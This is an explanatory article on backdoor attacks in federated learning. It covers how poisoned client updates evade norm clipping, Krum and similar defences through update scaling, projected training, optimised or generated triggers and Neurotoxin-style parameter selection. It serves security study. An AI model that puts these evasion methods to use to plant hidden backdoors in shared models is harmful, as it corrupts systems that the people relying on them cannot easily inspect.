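# How federated backdoor attacks evade norm thresholds and dimension-reduction defences

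## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server can check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread across many devices or institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, for instance a keyboard that learns to predict the next word from messages its users would rather not upload.

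Because this privacy hides both the data and the training from the server, a client can return a model that has learned something extra. The server can judge that model only by the change the client returns.

### One training round

A round starts when the server picks a random subset of clients and sends each the current global model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, sampled 10 of 100 clients per round for an image classifier, and 100 of about 83,000 Reddit users for a next-word predictor. Each sampled client runs a few passes of ordinary training over its own data (two, in those experiments), then subtracts the model it received from the trained model. The difference is its update, which has one number for every model parameter, or 2.7 million for the small image network in that study.

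The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old model:

G(new) = G(old) + Σ (n_k / n) · u_k

Here u_k is the update from client k, n_k is the number of training examples that client holds, n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round, and the sum runs over those clients. This is federated averaging, the most widely used aggregation rule according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

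Security researchers often drop the weights and count every client equally, giving each of m clients a share of 1/m. *FastSecAgg* (2020) states the rule in this form. They do this because a malicious client could otherwise gain more influence by claiming to have a huge dataset, as *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Averaging is a weak defence against backdoors. With ten clients and equal weights, a malicious update moves the global model by a tenth of the update's length. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an extra server-side factor reduced this to a hundredth. They found that a client that merely trained on poisoned data and sent its update unscaled had little effect, because the other updates cancelled most of its contribution and the global model soon lost the rest. An attacker can instead enlarge one update so that a single round is enough (a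 single-shot attack), or send updates of ordinary size over many rounds (a multi-shot attack).

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger. The model otherwise works normally. The trigger can be a small patch of pixels that the attacker stamps on an image, or a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds. They also taught a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

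The attacker therefore wants the backdoor to fire reliably without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs, since a visible drop would reveal the attack. Many early defences were designed for a simpler kind of sabotage, usually called a Byzantine attack, which aims to stop the model from learning at all.

Each of the two goals has its own metric. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. Papers disagree on which triggered inputs to count. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) counts only inputs from other classes, so a clean model should score close to zero. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) also counts inputs from the target class. If the target is "bird", a clean model that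 correctly classifies a bird adds to the ASR, so with c equally common classes its ASR should be about 1/c. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *MARS* reports an ASR of 9.34% with no attackers present.

So on a ten-class task, an ASR of 10% may mean that the attack did nothing. If the model still classifies every triggered bird image as a bird, an ASR of 55% under the inclusive count corresponds to 50% under the exclusive one, and the two counts agree at 100%. The choice of count matters most when the ASR is low, which is the range cited as evidence that a defence works.

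The measured success of an attack also depends on which rounds are counted. Dao and colleagues average the ASR over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. They also record its peak and how many rounds it stays above 50% after the attack stops. Under the Robust Learning Rate defence, a simple fixed-pattern trigger on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.3% over those last 30 rounds but had peaked at 100%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues would count that as a successful attack, because they consider a security hole dangerous even if it opens only some of the time.

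Evaluating a defence that rejects updates outright requires two more figures: the true positive rate (the share of malicious updates rejected) and the false positive rate (the share of honest updates rejected). A defence can do well on the first and badly on the second. Wan and colleagues tested FLAME, a defence that clusters updates by direction, on CIFAR-10 against an attack that simply enlarges its updates. FLAME rejected every malicious update, but also 31.25% of the honest ones, or five of the sixteen honest clients in a round. Composite scores can hide such weaknesses. Wan and colleagues combine all four figures into one score, and plain averaging with no defence gets 44.66 out of 100 in a run where the ASR was 99.68%, largely because a server that rejects nobody has a perfect false positive rate.

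### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker controls some clients, such as phones infected with malware. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume it has full control of each one, so it can choose the training data and procedure, edit the trained model before sending it, and change its approach from round to round. Clients under one attacker can also collude by sharing updates and triggers. The attacker does not control how honest clients train or how the server combines updates.

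The attacker usually has limited knowledge as well. In the setting of Dao and colleagues, it knows neither the other clients nor the aggregation rule. It can still estimate roughly what an ordinary update looks like, because the server sends the current global model to every malicious client it samples, and the attacker can train an honest copy on its own data.

Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows and controls. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's anomaly detector, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Wan and colleagues let attackers outnumber honest clients. The share of compromised clients can also be misleading. Dao and colleagues compromise 10 clients in 100 and sample 10 at random each round, so about a third of rounds include no malicious client. Wan and colleagues guarantee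 4 malicious clients among the 20 in every round. An attack that needs its clients to act together will look much better in the guaranteed setting.

Both groups assume an honest server that sees each update in full but has no access to the clients' data. Dao and colleagues also assume the server has no clean test data of its own.

### Length, position and similarity

Such a server holds a batch of very long lists of numbers. It can treat each list as an arrow in a space with one axis per parameter, then measure how long each arrow is, where its tip lies relative to the others, and how closely any two arrows point in the same direction.

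The Euclidean norm, or length, of the two-number update (3, 4) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The cosine similarity of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so the two point in almost the same direction. A value of 0 means they are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

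Which updates count as most similar can depend on whether the server measures distance or cosine similarity. The update (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4) but is 5 units away from it, while (4, 3) is only about 1.4 units away. A server that uses distance would therefore pair (3, 4) with (4, 3), and one that uses cosine similarity would pair it with (6, 8).

Each signal needs a premise about malicious updates before it is of any use, and Wan and colleagues sort existing defences by these premises.

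Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit. It assumes that a model which has learned the backdoor lies far from one which has learned only the main task, so a malicious client needs a longer update to reach it. Averaging also dilutes each client's update, which gives the attacker another reason to send a large one.

Defences that check the position of updates rely on the assumption that honest clients are all learning much the same task, so their updates should lie close together and a malicious one should lie apart. Multi-Krum adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and discards the updates with the largest totals. RFLBAT first uses principal component analysis to reduce the updates to the few directions in which they vary most, then looks for outliers there.

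Similarity checks are based on the premise that colluding clients all train towards the same trigger and target class. Their updates should then resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do, since honest clients have different data. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to updates that have high cosine similarity with each other.

The premises about position and similarity are in tension, because closeness to other updates is a sign of honesty under the first and of collusion under the second. Both can be true if honest updates are loosely grouped and malicious ones are tightly clustered away from them, which is roughly how careless attackers behave. But neither check will detect an attacker whose updates are about as scattered as the honest ones. Wan and colleagues argue more broadly that length, position and similarity are all only loosely tied to backdoors, since an update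 may be long, remote or unusually similar to others for innocent reasons, and a short, unremarkable one may carry a backdoor.

### Why honest updates differ

The more honest updates vary, the more room an attacker has, and in federated learning they vary a great deal. Textbook distributed training assumes that every machine holds a random sample of the same data (independent and identically distributed, or IID), so the loss on any one client's data is, on average, the loss on everybody's. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID when this assumption fails, which they regard as the normal case because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits. Clients also hold very different amounts of data. Honest training pulls each copy of the model towards its own client's data, so the updates spread out.

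Bagdasaryan and colleagues took an image model with 91% accuracy and trained it for 100 more rounds with 100 honest clients. At least once, 28 of these clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. A server that rejected models for poor accuracy would have rejected at least one model from each of those 28 honest clients.

Similarity thresholds are just as hard to set. In a round that Wan and colleagues examined, the cosine similarity between pairs of honest updates ranged from −0.54 to 0.77. A server rejecting suspiciously similar pairs would have to set its cut-off above 0.77 to avoid losing honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, by contrast, found honest updates almost exactly at right angles to one another, with hardly any variation. A threshold tuned on one of these systems seems unlikely to work on the other.

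The server can ignore unusual updates, but this can make the model less accurate, because federated learning is meant to learn from unusual clients too. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced the average with a median, which limits the influence of extreme updates, their word predictor's accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. That is a large loss for next-word prediction, where accuracy is always low. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues likewise conclude that non-IID data both help poisoning attacks and weaken robust aggregation.

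Most experiments create the variation artificially by splitting a dataset among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution. A single parameter controls how uneven the shares are, with smaller values making them more uneven. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the attack and defence literature, so two papers can test the same check on honest clients whose data vary by quite different amounts.

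### When the server cannot see the updates

All of this assumes that the server may inspect individual updates, which would compromise users' privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that a typical language model has, for each vocabulary word, at least one parameter that changes only if the word occurs in the client's text. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the words the user has recently typed.

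Their remedy, secure aggregation, works because the server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients hold the values 5 and 7 and agree on the mask 62, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first sends 5 + 62 = 67. The second sends 7 − 62 = −55, which wraps to 45. Each number on its own looks random to the server, but their sum is 112, which wraps to 12, the correct total. The full protocol does this for every entry of every update, and still works when up to a third of the clients drop out partway.

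Under secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the clients' updates, so it cannot compute the length, position or similarity of individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that this makes a backdoor attack easier, since the server can neither notice an odd update nor trace it to a client. The server also cannot readily replace the average with a more robust rule. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum can work with existing secure aggregation, which was designed for sums. Some designs give up privacy from the server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server reads every update unencrypted, and the cryptography protects clients only from other parties.

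Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem. They show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes how a client can attach such a proof, which can show that its hidden update is no longer than a given bound. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, built a system that can include these proofs and needs three rounds of communication per sum, regardless of the number of clients. By their account, the closest earlier system needs 9 to 13 rounds for a thousand clients. They guarantee that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range.

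This limits the method against backdoors, because an update can stay within the bound and still carry one. The method is also hard to extend from length to the other two signals, position and similarity. A client can prove something about its own update, but whether that update lies far from the others, or too closely resembles one of them, depends on updates the client has never seen. Checking position and similarity therefore generally requires a server that clients trust to read everything they send, which Dao and colleagues assume from the start.

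## Norm thresholds and how an update stays under them

The case for limiting the length of updates rests largely on one attack, model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced. The attacker tries to overwrite the global model in a single round with a model they have trained, which requires a very long update.

### Model replacement

Let G be the current global model and X a backdoored model that the attacker has trained from it. Averaging would shrink the plain update X − G, so the attacker enlarges it by the same factor beforehand. In the version of federated averaging that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, the server computes

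G(new) = G + (η / n) · Σ u_k

Here n is the number of clients in the whole system and η is the server's learning rate, a setting that controls how far the global model moves each round. The attacker sends

u = (n / η) · (X − G)

The two factors cancel, so the attacker contributes exactly X − G, and the new global model is X plus the other clients' contributions. The enlargement factor was 100 in both experiments, with η = 1 for the image classifier and η = 800 for the much larger word-prediction system.

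This works only if the other clients' updates add up to very little. They usually do once the model has nearly converged, because honest updates then reflect the quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. Early in training, the updates still share a strong common direction, and a backdoor planted at that stage soon disappeared.

With one malicious client in one round, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while main-task accuracy did not suffer. Enlarging the update also meant that repeated attacks needed far fewer compromised clients. To reach 50% backdoor accuracy on the word predictor, the attacker needed 8 compromised clients out of 80,000, compared with 400 for an attacker that only poisoned its training data.

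Scaling makes the update longer. If the backdoored model X lies 0.5 units from the global model G, a scaling factor of 100 produces an update of length 50. The length also depends on the backdoor. With a factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer word "palatable" raised this to 89.5, and replacing it with the common word "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Planting several backdoors at once also made the update longer. An attacker can shorten the update by choosing a smaller factor, which only partly replaces the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoor accuracy often stayed high even then.

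### Clipping and rejecting

Norm clipping applies one formula to every update Δ before averaging:

clipped Δ = Δ · min(1, M / ‖Δ‖)

The server leaves an update Δ unchanged if its length ‖Δ‖ is no more than the threshold M, and scales a longer update down to length M. For example, if M is 2 and ‖Δ‖ is 40, the server divides every entry by 20, which gives an update of length 2 in the same direction.

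A server can also reject long updates instead of clipping them. This blocks a careless attacker's update completely, whereas clipping only shrinks it. But rejection also discards long updates from honest clients, when clipping would at least keep their direction.

The two rules have the same effect on an attacker that knows M, because it will never send an update longer than M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption and treats the rules as equivalent. Keeping M secret is unlikely to help much. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, an attacker that has estimated the usual range of honest lengths can assume that M lies near the top of it, because a server that rejected most honest clients would have few updates left to average.

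Suppose a round has 20 clients of equal weight, and the nearest model containing the backdoor is 2 units from the global model. Without clipping, a single attacker must send an update of length 20 × 2 = 40 to reach that model in one round. With a threshold of 2, the server shrinks the update to length 2, which moves the global model by 2 / 20 = 0.1 after averaging. That is one-twentieth of the way to the backdoored model, which may be too little for the backdoor to work at all.

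### The EMNIST experiments

Sun and colleagues tested this defence on EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was a client with about 100 images, and the server sampled 30 clients a round. The backdoor made the model classify 7s by chosen writers as 1s. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s, so ordinary training worked against the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reserved all images with the backdoor feature for the attacker.

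In the main test of clipping, one attacker took part in every round, knew the threshold, and trained its model to keep its update under it. The test used thresholds of 3, 5 and 10. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. Because the attacker multiplied its update by 30 to offset averaging, its backdoored model had to stay within 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 units of the global model, respectively. A threshold of 3 largely defeated the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy.

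A threshold of 5 alone did not stop the attack. Sun and colleagues then added a little Gaussian noise to every parameter, which weakened the backdoor further with little harm to performance on the main task. They call this combination "weak" differential privacy. Full differential privacy also clips updates and adds noise, but it needs much more noise to guarantee that nobody can tell from the model whether a given client took part.

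In 2019, these results made clipping look like an adequate defence that needed little computation. Sun and colleagues claimed only that it limited the attacks known at the time. They noted that scaling up a constrained model might not be the best attack in a single round, and that an attacker who expected to be sampled many times might have better strategies.

The server's noise does very little to reverse the attacker's step. Suppose the server adds noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each of 2.7 million parameters. This moves the model by only about 0.01 along any one fixed direction, including the direction of the backdoor, but by about 0.01 × √2,700,000, or 16 units, across all directions together. If noise weakens a backdoor, it probably does so by disturbing the whole model, which should also damage ordinary predictions.

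Later experiments fit this explanation. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Enough noise could suppress the backdoor, but it lowered overall accuracy, and accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran a similar test on their word predictor with 1,000 clients a round. The backdoor still reached 25% accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, and the combinations of tight clipping and heavy noise that stopped it greatly reduced the accuracy of ordinary predictions.

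### Training a backdoor that fits

An attacker's simplest response to a threshold is to train the backdoored model without constraint and then rescale its update to length M. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this train-and-scale. If the attacker controls several clients in a round, each can send an update of length M, so the updates from z clients have a combined length of z · M before averaging. In their word-prediction experiment, five malicious clients out of 100 reached 50% backdoor accuracy with updates of normal length.

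Rescaling may not work when the backdoored model X is far from the global model G. Shrinking X − G to a twentieth of its length gives a model close to G, but X's training did not ensure that the backdoor works there. The attacker can instead search from the start for a backdoored model near G.

One way to do this is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss. Constrain-and-scale, also from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, uses

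loss = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures the model's errors on a mixture of ordinary and triggered inputs, so minimising it teaches the model both tasks. L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. The attacker can use the distance ‖X − G‖ for L_ano when the server applies a norm threshold, and can substitute another measure for other checks. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it makes the model less conspicuous but usually weakens the backdoor.

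Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale, which omits the penalty, worked better than constrain-and-scale when the detector measured only the update's length. They suggest that unconstrained training makes the largest changes to the weights that matter most for the backdoor, so the backdoor survives rescaling fairly well. Constrain-and-scale did better against more elaborate checks, such as comparing the direction of each submitted model with that of the previous global model.

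*3DFed*, a 2023 attack framework that combines several evasion techniques, also uses a constrained loss. According to *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), this loss rewards cosine similarity and penalises Euclidean distance between the attacker's model and the global one. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) gives a simplified version that keeps only the distance:

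loss = β · (average error on poisoned data) + (1 − β) · ‖X − G‖

With β = 0.001, distance has 999 times the weight of the backdoor. Yet Multi-Krum and FLARE, a defence that scores clients by peer evaluation, still caught the attack in that study's experiments. Neither defence checks update length. Under Multi-Krum, a very short update can be an outlier if the honest clients all moved in much the same direction.

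When honest updates scatter in all directions, however, a model close to the global model G is nearer to each of them than they are to one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this against Krum, which keeps only the most central model. A tiny fraction of malicious clients was enough to get the backdoored model chosen with high probability. So whether a short update also passes a position check depends on how the honest updates are arranged, which the attacker does not control.

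This weakness of distance penalties led some researchers to change only part of the network. In *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, Li (2026) trains with a penalty on distance from the global model, concentrates the backdoor in the most sensitive layers, and then clips the changes in the other layers.

A penalty discourages distance but does not guarantee any particular length. Projected gradient descent does. The attacker picks a radius δ no larger than the threshold and trains as usual, but at intervals it checks how far the model has moved. If X has left the ball of radius δ around G, the attacker moves it straight back to the surface:

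X ← G + δ · (X − G) / ‖X − G‖

If the model has moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5, and δ is 2, projection shortens the move to (1.2, 1.6). Training resumes from there.

Projection uses the same arithmetic as the server's clipping, but the attacker applies it during training. The server clips once, after training, which removes whatever part of the backdoor depended on the lost length. An attacker that projects during training can repair the damage by training further, looking for changes that help the backdoor while keeping the update within the norm threshold. It ends up with about the best backdoor it can find at that length.

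Sun and colleagues had already let their attacker use projection, but they combined it with enlargement, which forced the attacker to train in a much smaller ball. Wang and colleagues tried projection with and without enlargement. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the server sampled 10 of 200 clients each round, and the attacker took part every tenth round. With carefully tuned limits, both versions got past norm clipping, weak noise, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median. Projection without enlargement also got past Krum. The backdoors in these experiments used rare inputs, which probably made the task easier.

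Staying close to the global model can also weaken the backdoor. *A3FL* (2023), a paper on optimised triggers, reports that attacks that strictly limit the distance between local and global weights lose effectiveness, and that their triggers work much less well on the global model than on the attacker's own copy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some of their trigger sentences could not reach full accuracy at a small distance, because averaging with the other models destroyed the backdoor. In their image experiments, an attacker using a low learning rate found a backdoored model close to the global model, but backdoor accuracy fell soon after the attack before rising again. The models closest to the attacker's mostly lacked the backdoor, so the next honest updates moved the global model away from it. A higher learning rate avoided the drop but made the update more conspicuous.

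### Small steps over many rounds

An attacker that cannot cover the distance in one round can spread it over several. In the example with 20 clients and a threshold of 2, one attacker moves the global model by 0.1 a round. Four colluding clients pushing in the same direction move it by 0.4 a round, so they cover the 2 units in five rounds.

That assumes honest clients do not push the model back. Suppose instead that in each round honest training undoes a fixed share of the progress made so far, and the four colluders then add another 0.4. If the share is 10%, progress approaches a limit of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 units, and the model passes the 2-unit mark in the seventh round. If the share is 25%, the limit is 1.6, so the model never reaches 2 units. A lone attacker adding 0.1 a round fails even at 10%, because its limit is 1.

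Real training is more complicated than this example, but the example shows that clipping can stop an attack, not just delay it, by keeping the attacker's step small enough for honest updates to outweigh it. Whether they do depends on how often malicious clients take part and how strongly honest data contradict the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients held correctly labelled examples, found that the attack weakened as the share of compromised clients fell below 1%. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, normally gave the rare images only to the attacker. They varied the share of malicious clients from 0.5% to 5%, and in a separate series let the attacker take part as rarely as once in 100 rounds. The backdoor took hold more slowly when attackers took part less often, but it still took hold if training ran long enough.

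When Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare images to honest clients with correct labels, the attack weakened on all five of their tasks. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these images, and weaker when they held 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that honest training on these images erases the backdoor. Clipping may therefore have succeeded in 2019 in large part because of the choice of backdoor, since many people write 7s and honest clients had plenty of data to correct the model.

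Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker that poisoned its data but otherwise trained normally, without controlling the length of its update. Multi-Krum blocked this attack on CIFAR-10, but norm clipping did not. They think the attacker could still insert some of the backdoor in each round it joined. If so, an attacker facing only a norm threshold may not need projection or a penalty, because its updates still have enough influence after the server clips them.

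An update's direction matters as much as its length. Suppose the 16 honest clients in the example each send an update of length 2, and these updates are at right angles to one another, roughly as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed. Their sum has length 2 × √16 = 8, because they only partly reinforce one another. If four colluders send identical updates of length 2, their sum also has length 4 × 2 = 8. The colluders, a fifth of the clients, therefore move the model as far as the other four-fifths combined, although every update has the same length. A server that also checks similarity can easily spot identical updates.

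### Whether malicious updates are long

Dao and colleagues' BackFed benchmark tests clipping against some attacks whose updates certainly have large norms and others for which this is much less clear. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single-shot, fixed pattern | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, multi-shot, fixed pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 |
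| CIFAR-10, multi-shot, rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| FEMNIST, multi-shot, fixed pattern | 65.2 | 66.9 |

In the single-shot attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates to replace the global model. Clipping removes the enlargement, and because the attack has only one round, it fails completely. In the multi-shot attack, malicious clients train on batches in which just under a third of the images carry the trigger, and send their updates without enlarging them. Clipping lowers the attack success rate by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 but makes no useful difference on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer.

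These multi-shot attackers trained on poisoned data without penalising distance or projecting their models, and their updates were apparently too short for clipping to have much effect. The median and trimmed mean failed similarly. Dao and colleagues' explanation is that only part of each batch is poisoned, so the malicious model differs only slightly from the global one.

Clipping did better against one multi-shot attack, in which each malicious client plants only a fragment of the trigger, and reduced its ASR from 37.8% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10. That attack was already weak under plain averaging because it works best when clients with different fragments take part together, and random sampling often separates them. Clipping did little against optimised triggers, reducing the ASR of one such attack from 96.9% to 90.0% and leaving another at 100%.

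An attacker can deliberately make its updates shorter than honest ones. Wan and colleagues measured updates in a round with four clients running 3DFed and 16 honest clients. Some of the malicious updates were shorter than some honest ones, so no norm threshold could have separated the two groups.

These results suggest that an update's extreme length comes mainly from enlarging it, and much less from the backdoor. A norm threshold is therefore effective against model replacement and should stay in place, because without one a single client can take over the model in a single round. It gives much weaker protection against an attacker that can take part repeatedly.

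### What a lower threshold costs

With a norm threshold of M, if k of the m clients in a round are malicious and all m have equal weight, the malicious clients can move the global model by at most k · M / m in that round, whatever the backdoor or training method. The threshold does not limit the direction of the movement or the total over many rounds.

Lowering M reduces this maximum, but it helps the server only while M is above the length of honest updates, where lowering it affects only the attacker. In the example, cutting the threshold from 4 to 2 halves the colluders' step from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves honest updates of length 2 unchanged. Cutting it again from 2 to 1 halves every update in the round. The attack then takes about twice as long, but so does the honest clients' training, including their corrections to the backdoor.

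The best threshold is therefore close to the length of a typical honest update, but with non-IID data there may not be one typical length. A limit that suits most clients will shorten the updates of those whose data contain the most that the model hasn't yet learned. Bagdasaryan and colleagues decided against setting the threshold at the median update length because doing so greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Honest updates may also become shorter as training converges. If the threshold M stays fixed, an attacker that always sends an update of length M then gains influence relative to the other clients.

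A threshold also doesn't remove a backdoor already in the model, and a tight one could even help preserve it by limiting the later honest updates that would have to overwrite it. Dao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered the server's learning rate, which shrinks every change to the global model. The backdoor took longer to plant but also lasted longer.

Clipping itself did not prolong the fixed-pattern backdoor in the CIFAR-10 runs. After the attack stopped, the attack success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and for 127 under clipping. But with clipping, the rate was already hovering around 50% when the attack ended, so a slightly higher or lower rate could have changed the 127-round count considerably.

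Norm clipping at a moderate threshold appears to reduce accuracy only slightly when all clients are honest. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch with no attacker present, main-task accuracy was 74.8% under plain averaging and 73.3% under norm clipping, the smallest loss among the seven robust aggregation rules they compared. Accuracy under the median was 54.1%.

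## Backdoors that need only a small change

A norm threshold limits how far malicious clients can move the global model, so the attack's success also depends on how far they need to move it. In the earlier example, one attacker could move it by 0.1 units a round. If the attacker can find a backdoor only 0.1 units away, a single update of ordinary size is enough to install it, and clipping doesn't shrink that update.

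How far an attacker must move the model's parameters to add a backdoor depends partly on the trigger and partly on which parameters the attacker changes. A model needs less retraining if the trigger pattern already makes it more likely to predict the target class.

### Tuning the trigger

A fixed trigger such as a white square means nothing to a clean model, so the attacker has to teach the association entirely through the model's parameters. An attacker that optimises its trigger starts from the other end. It holds the parameters still and adjusts the pixels of the patch until the current model tends to output the target class. In symbols, it looks for the trigger δ that minimises the average over its own images of

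L(x ⊕ δ, t; G)

Here x ⊕ δ is an image x with the trigger stamped on it, t is the target class, G is the current global model, and L is the classification loss, which is small when the model outputs t.

A trigger tuned to G may stop working once other clients' updates have changed G. The A3FL attack therefore adds a second model, G′, as a pessimistic guess at what the global model might become. The attacker makes G′ by training a copy of G to classify triggered images correctly, as a server might if it knew the trigger and wanted to remove the backdoor. It then looks for a trigger that works on both models, by minimising the average of

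L(x ⊕ δ, t; G) + λ · L(x ⊕ δ, t; G′)

The attacker alternates between improving the trigger for several steps and training G′ a little further to unlearn it. The weight λ falls as G′ becomes less like G, because a copy that had completely unlearned the trigger would make it too hard to find an effective one. The malicious client then trains its local model on images carrying the final trigger and sends the update.

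*A3FL* reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of them sampled each round, and an attack lasting 100 rounds. With norm clipping and only one compromised client, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.75%, while the best of four rival attacks reached 13.9%. With five compromised clients, the ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended.

G′ seems to contribute less to these results than tuning the trigger on G does. Under norm clipping, varying the weight on G′, even down to zero, changed the ASR by about half a percentage point. In a separate test with 20 compromised clients and plain averaging, the attack reached 100% ASR with or without G′. A thousand rounds later, the ASR was 84.65% with G′ and 69.01% without it, so G′ mainly helps the backdoor last longer.

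Optimising the trigger seems to help by making each accepted update more effective, and doesn't necessarily make the update look more benign. During one attack, Krum selected A3FL's malicious clients only twice, less often than it selected clients with fixed triggers. Yet A3FL's ASR quickly rose to 100% once Krum had selected one of its updates, while the fixed-trigger attacks did worse.

A3FL's released code lets pixel values in triggered images range from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues object that valid inputs must lie between 0 and 1. They report that the attack weakened significantly when they fixed this, but give no figure for the drop. Whether the objection holds depends on how the code scales its images. A common method subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, which can turn an ordinary white pixel into a value near 2.

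In Dao and colleagues' own benchmark, A3FL still averaged 96.9% on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, so the attack does not depend entirely on the error. But they compromised 10 clients in 100, so the 99.75% result for a single client is more doubtful. On the small greyscale images of FEMNIST, A3FL averaged 60.1%, slightly below the 65.2% for a fixed pattern. Dao and colleagues think such images leave the attacker too little room to optimise.

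### Generating a faint trigger for each image

Anyone who looks at an image can see a patch in its corner. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *IBA* (2023), replaced the patch with faint noise spread over the whole picture. A small neural network, the generator g, takes in an image and produces noise to suit it:

T(x) = x + g(x), where no entry of g(x) is larger than ε in size

Limiting how much any single pixel can change keeps the noise spread out. Limiting only the noise's L2 norm would let the generator concentrate the noise in a few pixels, which could make the trigger easier to find for defences that try to reconstruct it.

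The attack has two phases. At first the attacker trains only the generator, so that the malicious client's local model f assigns T(x) to the target class:

minimise the sum of L(f(x + g(x)), t) over the client's images

The client's own model stays clean during this phase, and the updates it sends are honest. Once the generator is successful enough, with a threshold of 85% in the experiments, the client starts to poison its model. It now minimises

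α · L(f(x), y) + β · L(f(T(x)), t)

where y is the correct label and the two weights are equal. Meanwhile the attacker gradually tightens ε to a sixth of its starting value, making the noise harder to see, and retrains the generator at intervals to keep up with the global model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one attacker taking part every tenth round. The attack success rate (ASR) was 85.6% with no defence and 95.1% under norm clipping, with no sign that clipping helped. Krum held the ASR to 27.1%, but it rose to 50.3% when the attacker also used projection and to 66.0% when the attacker enlarged the projected update. Main-task accuracy under Krum was about 3 points lower than with no defence.

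The effect also lasted in a separate run, where the ASR fell only from 87.5% to 83.2% in the 250 rounds after the attacker left. Over the same period, the ASR of an attack that splits a fixed trigger among several clients fell from 69.6% to 42.6%. However, the IBA attacker in this run had also restricted its poisoning to parameters that honest training rarely changes, so the trigger may not fully explain the difference.

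### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

That restriction follows Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack designed to make backdoors last. Honest updates erase a backdoor by overwriting the parameters that hold it, so Neurotoxin puts the backdoor in parameters that those updates rarely change. The attacker ranks parameters by the size of their recent gradients, which measure how strongly ordinary training changes each one, and cancels its own changes to the highest-ranked ones.

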